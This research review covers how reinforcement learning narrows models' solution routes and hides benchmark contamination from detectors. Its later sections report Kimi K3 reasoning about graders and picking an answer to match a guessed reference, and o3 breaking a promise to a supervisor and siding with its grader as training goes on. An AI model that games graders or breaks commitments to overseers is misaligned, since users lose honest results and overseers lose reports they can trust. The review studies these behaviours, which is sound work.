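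The researchers then supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, the PPO model completed a solution in the chosen family 21.2% of the time with the opening and 1.8% without it. Part of that difference arises because the model has to choose the family itself when it has no opening. Comparing the same openings across training is more informative. Completion rose from 11.3% at step 50 to 21.2% at step 275, so the model got better at finishing routes that it was starting less often.

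An abandoned route seems to survive better if it was once common. The model used 28 families at step 50 that it never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, it still completed them 52.9% of the time. The figure was only 8.7% for a wider set of 276 families that the late model never entered. The paper's title therefore describes the formerly common routes better than the rest.

### Restoring some of the lost routes

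If the model can still carry out some solution methods but no longer starts them, changing how it begins should help more than changing how it presents its answer. Zhou and Li tested several changes on 100 puzzles, with 64 attempts at each.

| Change to the step-275 PPO model | Pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Force a different first operation | 28.6% | 10.4% |
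| Choose tokens more randomly | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Blend some later layers with their step-50 versions | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Blending the layers raised coverage by 37% without lowering accuracy, though coverage stayed far below what the model had reached at step 50 with more attempts. A simple version of the explanation doesn't easily account for the failure of the forced operation. Zhou and Li suggest that, besides the operation, the model needs a first number that can lead to a solution. When they divided the attempts among all the workable entrances, coverage at step 275 rose by 7.7 points over ordinary sampling. The same procedure made almost no difference at step 50, when the model was still using many entrances on its own.

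They also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. They fine-tuned the same starting model used in the GRPO run, varying the number of solutions per puzzle in the examples. Coverage was 47.1% with one solution per puzzle and 76.6% with up to eight. The most accurate fine-tuned model, trained with up to four, had 33.3% pass@1 and 70.9% coverage, compared with 42.9% pass@1 and 26.8% coverage for the late GRPO model.

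A model can evidently learn to solve these puzzles while keeping most of the routes. But the comparison gave imitation an advantage, because a program had picked example solutions with different first steps and GRPO had no such guidance. The GRPO model also still did better on single attempts. When Zhou and Li continued training the four-solution model with GRPO, the randomness of its output became very low. This suggests narrowing had begun again, although they didn't report the model's coverage.

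The effect was milder on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. Across six of them, RLVR raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's pass@1 from 37.9% to 51.0% and left pass@64 at about 76%. But the entropy of the model's first calculations fell by 30%. On one primary-school problem, the base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. The RLVR version never did so in 64 attempts and usually set up an equation.

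Olmo 3 7B behaved differently. Between its supervised version and its final RLVR version, pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, pass@64 rose from 78.1% to 82.8%, and the entropy of its first calculations barely changed. RLVR therefore does not always narrow the search. Olmo's training differed from Qwen's in too many ways to tell which difference prevented the narrowing.

### Problems that training brings within reach

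Yuan, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can gain new abilities even when its pass@k falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%.

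Yuan, Chen and colleagues blame the losses on overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still make the model rely on a few favoured approaches. In their experiment, most updates were on problems the model had already solved at least once. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

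They tested the explanation by updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks then rose above the base model's. A method built on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3% (three more problems out of 30) and roughly matched the base model on three other benchmarks. Concentrating on failures may have a drawback, since *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning hard problems can make a model forget easy ones.

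These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that RLVR adds nothing, but they don't prove that it creates abilities from scratch. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row (0.999^256), so "previously unsolvable" may sometimes mean "very rarely solved". When all eight attempts in a group fail, there is also no correct attempt to reinforce, so training can only push the model away from its usual mistakes. That may make it more likely to use a correct approach it already had.

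*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets the crossing curves as a change in how success is spread across problems, not as a fixed ceiling on ability. This interpretation fits both sides' results better than either pure extension or pure sharpening. It also suggests that a developer targeting a benchmark could keep training for small gains in pass@1 long after the range of solvable problems had begun to shrink. This last point is an inference, since none of these studies compares benchmark-like problems with a broader mixture while keeping the rest of the training the same.

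### Variety across attempts and search within a trace

All these measures of range compare separate attempts, not the exploration within one trace. A model could start every attempt at the seating problem with the block method, then try and reject several other methods before answering. Its traces would be long, but sampling it 64 times might add little. Another model could write 64 short traces that each use a different method from the start.

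In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to imitate long traces with the same models after RLVR, and found that the two kinds of exploration moved in opposite directions. From a shared partial solution to an AIME problem, Qwen3-8B produced an average of 2.25 fewer distinct continuations in 128 samples after RLVR. But a version trained on mazes became better at turning back from dead ends, and the average probability of the backtracking move rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. When the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into a mathematics solution, the mathematics model also recovered more often after RLVR, by 5.5 percentage points.

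Training can also produce the opposite combination, with less exploration within each trace but more problems solved across repeated attempts. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained an Olmo 3 model on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning cut tentative guesses from 2.0 to 0.6 per trace and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08, while the longest runs of calculating and checking doubled in length. Pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, rose from 23% to 29%. When training also rewarded unusual correct solutions, the model backtracked more and pass@32 reached 36%.

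Trace length isn't a reliable sign of narrowing either. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), reinforcement learning on research ideas made a model's traces shorter, and late in training 119 of 128 sampled ideas were versions of two ideas. RLVR often makes traces longer, as with R1-Zero, and the same loss of variety could occur in those cases.

These results suggest that a model can explore at length and still always start the same way, but no experiment here shows both at once. The Countdown traces were short, with at most 1,024 tokens. Among the 7-billion-parameter models that Zhou and Li tested on mathematics, one that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's long traces had nearly the most varied first calculations. Saha and colleagues come closest to showing the combination directly, because their mathematics models had learned to write long traces before RLVR made their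 continuations less varied.

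## What happens when test questions were in the training data

The models in the Countdown and mathematics experiments lost variety without seeing any test questions. Contamination can make a score misleading more directly, and its effects depend on when the leak happens. Test questions can enter during pretraining, when a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, or later, among the worked examples for supervised fine-tuning or the problems for reinforcement learning. A model might produce a short trace because it is recalling the answer, but existing experiments give little support to the idea that leaks make traces shorter.

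### Leaks that fade and return

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) deliberately leaked test questions into the training data of four small open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model, continuing its pretraining on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For only one version, the first 2 billion tokens also contained five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. The difference between the two versions' scores measures the effect of the leak.

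The contaminated model's score jumped when the test questions appeared in its training data, then fell as training continued. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the gap between it and the uncontaminated model was close to zero. The researchers then trained both models further on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no leaked test questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The gap reopened to about 2 to 4 points in nearly every case, so testing the models only straight after pretraining would have missed the leak's lasting effect.

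Gaps of this size are close to the limit of what the test can measure. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if two models each solve about 60% of them, the paper's formula gives a margin of error of roughly 3.7 points on the difference. That margin is probably too wide because both models answer the same questions, but it also leaves out variation between training runs. The gap reopened in almost every model, which is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

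### Whether the wider gain is overfitting

After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models gained an advantage only on the leaked tests, but after GRPO they also did somewhat better on similar tests that hadn't leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim used GSMPlus as the unleaked counterpart of GSM8K, and HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, as the counterpart of MBPP.

The GRPO result may not count as overfitting. Suppose a contaminated model beats an otherwise identical clean model by 3 points on the leaked test and by 2 points on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Only the 1-point difference is benchmark overfitting in the strict sense. The other 2 points are ability, even though the model gained it by training on leaked questions. Test questions are good practice material, and these were in the same format that the researchers later used for testing. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect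 that both the practice and the matching format helped.

In mathematics, the excess on the leaked test grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning. After GRPO, it shrank with model size and became negative. Taken at face value, this means the larger GRPO models gained only general skill from the leak.

GSMPlus is a weak test of whether the gains generalize, because its questions are edited versions of GSM8K questions. A model that remembers how to solve the original may find the edited version easier without being better at unrelated problems. HumanEval's tasks are separate from MBPP's, so a gain there is stronger evidence, but the two benchmarks differ in difficulty. The results show that GRPO spread the benefit beyond the exact questions that leaked, but not how far.

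### Gains from random rewards

The suspected leak of MATH-500 into Qwen2.5's training data could explain why, in several studies, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that benchmark even when the rewards were random or wrong. Such rewards shouldn't teach a model any mathematics, and the same procedure did little for Meta's Llama 3.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment and traced the gains to contamination.

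In one study, researchers gave each model the first 60% of a test question and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time on MATH-500 and 20% of the time on AIME 2024, compared with 3.8% and 0% for Llama. Qwen never reproduced the rest of a question from AIME 2025 or a 2025 version of LiveMathBench, both of which are newer than Qwen2.5. This is very strong evidence that many of the older questions were in Qwen2.5's training data.

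The authors then needed problems that couldn't have leaked, so they wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They called the result RandomCalculation. The answers often run to many decimal places, so they gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one (the actual formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero). If the correct answer is 10 and the model gives 10.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.725.

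With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on 5-step and 10-step problems, and eventually did better than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. So reinforcement learning could improve the model on problems that weren't in its training data, but only when the rewards were correct.

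The standard conversation format considerably lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500. Much of the original gain from training only brought the score back to the level the model reached without that format.

It is less certain that contamination explains everything else. Apart from the leak, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 because it contains only arithmetic and uses a different reward. Random rewards might strengthen some existing habit, such as writing out code, that helps with competition problems but not with long sums. However, *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that responses before and after training with random rewards overlapped much more on MATH-500 (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on RandomCalculation (about 0.25). We would expect this if training were bringing out remembered text, but competition problems may simply have more standard solutions, which would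 also increase the overlap.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-7B received only the opening of a question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly supplied the rest, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, then wrote out a complete solution with the right answer, 7. Other responses to incomplete questions also contained coherent reasoning, and some included Python code that nobody ran. The model may have memorized the solutions along with the questions, or memorized only the questions and worked out the solutions. Either way, memorization didn't shorten these responses to bare answers.

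### Test questions with worked traces

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied leaks in which test questions appear in the training data together with reasoning traces. They turned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a reasoning model by training it to imitate long traces. For the contaminated version, they included half the questions from each of six benchmarks, with traces from a stronger reasoning model, and held out the other half for comparison.

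Clean training raised the average pass@1 by 11.30 points over the starting model, and including the leaked test questions added another 8.82. The researchers then trained both the clean and contaminated versions with GRPO on clean problems, and did the same with Llama 3.1.

| Average pass@1 | Qwen, before GRPO | Qwen, after GRPO | Llama, before GRPO | Llama, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 38.4% | 40.5% | 33.3% | 35.4% |
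| Examples with leaked questions | 47.2% | 45.6% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| Gap (points) | 8.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 6.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that 7.14 points of inflation remained in Qwen after GRPO, but they compare the contaminated model after GRPO with the clean model before it. The difference between the two models after GRPO is 5.0 points. More than half of Qwen's inflation therefore survived GRPO, as did most of Llama's.

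GRPO hid the leak much more than it removed it. The researchers tried ten methods of telling leaked questions from unleaked ones and measured each by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen leaked question a higher score than a randomly chosen unleaked one. Guessing gives 50%. These are the averages for five of the methods on Qwen.

| What the method looks at | Before GRPO | After 64 steps | After 156 steps |
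|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the response, relative to another model | 89.1% | 80.1% | 71.8% |
| Probability of the least likely tokens | 75.0% | 61.3% | 50.9% |
| Probability of the most likely tokens | 69.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Similarity between repeated responses | 55.8% | 55.3% | 53.5% |
| Ability to complete the question's text | 52.8% | 52.5% | 52.6% |

The detection methods that worked at first all depend on the model being more confident in its answers to questions it saw in training. GRPO made it more confident on unseen questions too, so the difference shrank. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this to the clip function in GRPO's formula. In a version without clipping, one detector's AUROC fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. Further supervised training on clean examples didn't hide the leak.

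Asking a model to complete the text of a question revealed MATH-500 contamination in Qwen2.5, but that test was almost useless here, even before GRPO. Fine-tuning had taught the model to produce the responses but not the questions. A model can therefore show no contamination on this test and still have learned from the benchmark.

The researchers also fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on leaked questions with traces. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. The method that had reached 89% on the earlier Qwen model reached only 52% to 66% on these four. Confidence rose about equally on the leaked and unleaked halves of the benchmarks, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the models had learned ways of reasoning that carried over to similar questions.

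If they are right, some of the higher score might be real improvement on that type of question. We can't tell how much, because the paper gives one score for each benchmark without separating the leaked half from the rest. Greater confidence on the unleaked half doesn't guarantee more correct answers there.

These models had learned the leaked questions by imitating full reasoning traces, so nothing in their training encouraged them to answer briefly. Their repeated responses to leaked questions were hardly more alike than their responses to other questions, which suggests they were not reciting one fixed text. In the first Qwen model, confidence inside the trace revealed the contamination. A detector that used only the thinking tokens had an AUROC of 75%, compared with 64% for one that used only the text after them. A contaminated model can produce what looks like a full search, so the length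 of its trace would give a reader no reason to suspect contamination.

### Reinforcement learning on test questions

When test questions are included in reinforcement learning, the model sees the questions but no solutions to copy. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding test questions to a short GRPO run made no clear difference to Qwen's score (39.7%, against 40.5% with clean problems only), while Llama's score was about 2 points higher than with clean problems only. A longer run might have more effect, but this kind of leak seems to have a smaller immediate effect than training on worked traces.

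It may still change how the model solves the leaked problems. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, propose that a model settles more firmly on one line of reasoning for problems on which it earned rewards. To measure this, they use token-level entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token:

Hₜ = − Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

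The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and p(v) is the probability the model gives it. Suppose a model starting the seating problem gives "block" and "fix" a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is then log 2, or about 0.69. After "120 × 6 =", the model is nearly certain to write 720, and the entropy is close to zero. Calculating Hₜ at each token shows where the model was uncertain.

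Low entropy alone doesn't reveal a leak, because reinforcement learning also makes models more certain on problems they haven't seen. Tao and colleagues therefore test whether the model can leave its usual path, with a method they call Self-Critique. The model first solves the problem, always choosing its most likely token. The researchers then show it that response and ask for a different line of reasoning. They compare the entropy records E₁ and E₂ of the two responses:

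Score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (shorter length / longer length)

The cosine is high when uncertainty rises and falls at the same positions in both responses. If the cosine is 0.5 and the responses have 800 and 1,000 tokens, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A high score suggests that the model repeated its first approach when asked for a different one, which the method treats as a sign of a leak.

The researchers deliberately leaked AIME problems and two kinds of logic puzzle into the reinforcement learning data of two 7-billion-parameter models. Self-Critique had an average AUROC of 70% on one model and 64% on the other, while probability-based methods stayed near 50%. Leaked problems therefore tended to show a stronger collapse onto one path, but they overlapped a lot with clean problems. Each AIME test had only 15 leaked and 15 clean problems, so an AUROC of 72% has a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

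Earlier leaks can also make the signal less clear. On GSM8K, which many models have probably seen in pretraining, Self-Critique reached only 59%. It reached 88% on the tenth of the questions with the weakest signs of an earlier leak.

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results from a later test, which tried to distinguish 30 of each model's training problems from 30 AIME 2026 problems. The test used three open models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The paper also proposed a new method, which measures how much a model's activations change when key information is removed from a question and how stable they are when the question is reworded.

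| AUROC | Eurus | LIMR | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | 70% | 44% | 42% |
| Probability of the response | 68% | 73% | 49% |
| Activations (LaRA) | 63% | 80% | 54% |

On two of the models, Self-Critique did slightly worse than guessing. When Gwak and colleagues gave LIMR more reinforcement learning on the same 30 problems, the result went from 44% to 40% and then 46%, so the extra training didn't produce the expected pattern.

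All these numbers are hard to interpret because the leaked and clean problems came from different sources. A detector could succeed because AIME 2026 problems are harder or worded differently, or fail because such differences hide the effect of the leak. Narrowing on rewarded problems is plausible and has some evidence behind it, but it isn't yet a reliable sign of contamination.

### The missing comparison of trace lengths

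The most direct test would compare the same model's trace lengths on leaked and unleaked questions of equal difficulty. None of these five studies reports that comparison among its main results, and none reports whether the commitment point comes earlier on leaked questions.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who plotted average response length for each benchmark. Length hardly changed after GRPO, although the leak became much harder to detect. A different training method gave responses of similar length but left the leak easy to detect. Average length therefore didn't track how easy the leak was to detect, but the averages don't show whether the leaked questions got shorter responses than the others. Tao and colleagues include length only as a ratio between two responses to the same question, so two short responses and two long ones can get the same score.

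The link between recall and short traces is therefore still a guess. It may hold when a model has memorised little more than an answer. But a model that has learned a question together with a long worked trace could reproduce that trace's length, including its pauses and rechecks, so recall could also cause long traces. The commitment point might be a better sign of recall than trace length, since recall could move it earlier without shortening the trace.

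The contaminated models that Wang and colleagues trained would suit such a test. The researchers chose the leaked half of each benchmark at random, so the two halves should be about equally difficult. The larger benchmarks would be more useful, since OlympiadBench has 337 questions in each half and an AIME exam set has only 15.

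## Kimi K3, a model that reasons at length about its grader

The traces of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, often include reasoning about who will grade the answer and how. This is easier to notice than contamination, since a contaminated model's trace can look like an ordinary search. Some testers took K3's reasoning about graders as a sign that Moonshot had trained it for benchmarks. Others found that it did very well on unpublished tasks.

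### Counting mentions of the grader

LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* analyses 2,544 runs of K3 on short biology tasks, all at its maximum reasoning setting. The researchers searched each reasoning trace for phrases about a grader (the program or model that marks answers), a reference solution, or how the test was built. They counted a run if its trace contained at least one such phrase.

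By this measure, K3 referred to the evaluation in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10% to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5. K3 mentioned all three things together in about 20% of its runs, while the Claude and GPT models each did so in at most 2%.

LatchBio treats these rates as a lower bound, since a model can discuss its grader using phrases that aren't on the search list. But the search can also overcount. The list includes "reference solution", which in a laboratory can mean a liquid of known composition, and "how this task is", which a model might write while working out how the task is organised. All the models faced the same benchmarks, so false matches like these probably don't explain a lead as large as K3's.

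Longer traces also have more chances to contain a match. If each 1,000 words had a 5% chance of mentioning a grader, a 2,000-word trace would have a 10% chance of containing a mention, and an 8,000-word trace would have a 34% chance. The researchers report that their results held when they counted matches per 1,000 words, which largely answers this objection.

LatchBio may not have been able to read the same kind of text from every model. K3's weights are public, so anyone can see its whole trace. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's traces, and a summary of a GPT-5.6 trace could easily leave out a passing remark about a grader. LatchBio doesn't say whether it had full traces from the closed models. It suspects that those models also detect when they are being tested but are less explicit about it. The 61% figure is therefore better evidence about K3 than about how K3 differs from its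 rivals.

### Tasks that never mention a grader

Because the benchmarks themselves might have prompted K3's talk of evaluation, LatchBio compared two kinds of task from BioSecBench-Refusal, which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. In the first, the model had to classify a request and save its decision in a file called eval_answer.json. In the second, it had to carry out the request and write "finished" to a text file, and the researchers removed every mention of evaluation. K3 referred to the evaluation in 26% of runs on the first kind and 29% on the second, both nearly eight times the rate of any other model.

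K3 evidently doesn't need an explicit mention of a grader to reason about one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, though, because the task also changed. The second kind also still contained clues: some requests were so plainly dangerous that they looked like safety tests, and K3 identified the "finished" file as the sort of signal that automated tests use. LatchBio calls the graders in these traces nonexistent, but K3 was taking a safety benchmark, so its inference was reasonable. The experiment shows that K3 infers a test from slight clues, but not that it reasons about nonexistent graders during ordinary work.

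An independent safety audit by Anzen Research also found that K3 was aware of being evaluated in nearly all cases, even when it did nothing wrong. The habit is therefore less likely to be specific to LatchBio's tasks.

### Working backwards from a guessed answer

Thinking about a grader does more harm when it changes the answer. In one of LatchBio's examples, K3 was looking for the top-scoring DNA motif, a short pattern that particular proteins attach to. It ran several versions of the analysis with different random seeds, and the top motif differed between them. K3 then considered which motif the task's designer had most likely found. It chose FOSL1 and reported its score of 17.45, although another motif had scored highest in that run, with 17.49.

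The two motifs' scores differ by about 0.2%, and if random seeds can change the winner, there may be no good scientific reason to prefer either. But K3 chose between them by guessing what the designer had found, so its answer gives a scientist no independent evidence. Rerunning an analysis with different seeds is normally good practice, so someone who saw only the commands might mistake K3's reruns for a careful search.

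Across its benchmarks, LatchBio found that runs with this kind of reasoning tended to score lower and used about four times as many output tokens and as much time. Difficulty could produce the same pattern, since hard tasks lead to longer runs and more failures. A stuck model may also start looking for hints about what the task's author wanted, in which case the talk of graders would result from the failure. The researchers ran each task three times but don't report comparing runs of the same model on the same task.

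The fourfold difference also doesn't measure how much K3 wrote about graders. A single phrase is enough to mark a run, so a very long marked run might contain only a sentence or two about them.

LatchBio also looked for a loss of variety by having Claude Opus 4.8 rate how similar the three attempts at each task were, from 0 to 10. K3 averaged 8.66 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 8.62. Grok 4.5, which had no detected references to the evaluation, was the most repetitive at 8.91. These ratings give no evidence that Moonshot's training narrowed K3's search more than other companies' training narrowed their models'.

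### Second place on private tasks

The best evidence for K3's ability comes from AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work with private tasks. Models must produce spreadsheets, presentations and interface mock-ups from large collections of files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks K3 second on the benchmark.

| Model | AA-Briefcase rating | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1574 | 67 |
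| Kimi K3 | 1543 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1501 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 816 | 54 |

These are Elo ratings, as in chess. Under the usual formula, Fable 5, with its 31-point lead, would win about 54% of direct comparisons with K3, and K3 would win about 98% of those with its predecessor, K2.6.

K3 is unlikely to have memorised answers to private tasks. Moonshot may have trained it on similar office work, but skill that carries over to new tasks isn't overfitting. But Artificial Analysis grades the work partly against a rubric, where K3's pass rate was 51%, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A habit of working out what a grader will look for could help with a rubric. The result is much better evidence against leaked answers than against reasoning aimed at the grader.

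K3 averaged 56.4 minutes and $10.57 per task, but neither figure directly measures how much it reasoned. Its 120,000 output tokens cost only $1.80 at Moonshot's price of $15 per million. Most of the remaining cost must come from input, including text that the model rereads at each of its 83 turns. Moonshot's slow service accounts for some of the time.

K3 wrote nearly three times as much per task as K2.6, which used 42,000 tokens. It took about 1.5 times as many turns and wrote about 1.9 times as much in each. Just after the release, however, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6 on its broader Intelligence Index and scored 13 points higher. K3 therefore does not write more on every kind of task. The increase appeared on long tasks with many files, where extra work is more likely to be useful.

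The same report's results on a test of factual knowledge imply that K3 answered about 28% of all questions wrong, up from about 26% for K2.6. The hallucination rate rose much more, from 39% to 51%, which could seem to support the overfitting reading, as if K3 had learned to offer a plausible answer whenever it didn't know. But that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, and K3 got many more right (46%, up from 33%).

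### Other independent tests

K3's ranking varies a lot between tests. It performed roughly like Claude Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's biology tasks but beat the newer Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, but far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

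K3 had scored close to the best American models on coding benchmarks, so we would expect the large gap in hacking if its training had concentrated on popular tests. We would also expect it if Moonshot had done less work on hacking. The Decoder suggests another possible cause, distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which keeps K3's size and pretraining. The company put much more computation into the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). The score on a harder version of the Intelligence Index rose from 44 to 55, which at the time was just above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). K3.1 Pro used 150 million output tokens on the index, compared with a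 median of 87 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

K3.1 Pro looks less impressive on GDPx, a very hard benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the top six places in Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). The sixth scored only 10.1%, so no Moonshot model scored higher than that. This is weak evidence of overfitting, because at least four of the six are newer than K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro had also fallen 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index by December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

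K3.1 Pro's gains over K3 show that more training after pretraining can raise scores a great deal. None of these later tests measures how often K3.1 Pro writes about graders, so we can't tell whether the extra reinforcement learning made it do so more often.

### Ember-1 and the possibility of plain waste

K3's traces could also be longer than necessary without being aimed at graders or benchmarks. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models, trained K3 further to reason more briefly. *Introducing Ember-1* (2026) claims that the resulting model matches K3's quality with 40% fewer tokens. It reports reasoning 35% to 50% shorter with no loss of accuracy across seven benchmarks and two customers' live traffic.

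Fireworks sells Ember-1, so these are a vendor's claims about its own product. Park (2026) points out in *Ember-1*, a Korean summary of the announcement, that the company also hasn't disclosed the training algorithm. Park notes that Ember-1 scored slightly below K3 on Bedside Bench, a set of 500 clinical cases. On the average of five other benchmarks, Ember-1 scored above K3 at maximum effort. "Similar quality" seems to describe these results fairly, but "no loss" is too strong for the clinical result.

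Fireworks AI first tried turning down K3's effort setting and found that quality fell too much. Independent figures from Artificial Analysis also show a large drop, from 44 on its index at maximum effort to 17 at low effort, though the two scores may come from different versions of the index, so the exact gap is uncertain. If both results hold, K3's traces contain a lot of unnecessary text, but lowering the effort setting also removes useful reasoning, while retraining can apparently be more selective.

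Fireworks doesn't say what the removed text contained. As with other models trained to be brief, that text may still have been useful in the original K3. Some of it could have been speculation about graders, so wasted reasoning and reasoning about graders may overlap. Running Ember-1 on LatchBio's tasks and repeating the keyword search would show how much they overlap.

### Training that makes a model side with its grader

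K3's comments about graders are only indirect evidence of what drives its answers, because a model can mention a grader and then ignore it, or aim to satisfy a grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured whether the models' behaviour changed too. The paper defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with those beliefs.

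They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

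gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), with logit(R) = log(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often the first copy used comprehensions, and R₂ is how often the second did. If the rates were 80% and 40%, the gap would be 1.39 − (−0.41), or about 1.8. A positive gap means the model followed the grader's preference. That preference needs to conflict with the users' because otherwise a model might adopt it by assuming that users share it.

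Højmark and colleagues applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. It changed much less when the documents described a conflict between the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later versions weren't just more responsive to any stated preference. The researchers also concluded that longer reasoning, which might have given later versions more chance to recall the documents, didn't account for the rise.

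In a second experiment, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, but it had already done so at about that rate before it saw any of the documents, so this belief didn't make it less honest. The opposite belief nearly stopped it from breaking the promise. This suggests that the late version had been acting as though finishing the task earned the reward.

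Counting words would not have detected most of this change. In separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions both wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts and aimed their final actions at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where the model never mentioned grading. So a low count in LatchBio's search doesn't show that a model ignores its grader.

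These results make K3's reasoning about its grader weaker evidence of benchmark-targeted training. OpenAI's run was meant to improve general capabilities, yet it made o3 more inclined to side with the grader. Moonshot could have produced K3's habit in the same way, without choosing training problems to resemble particular tests. But the evidence comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks.

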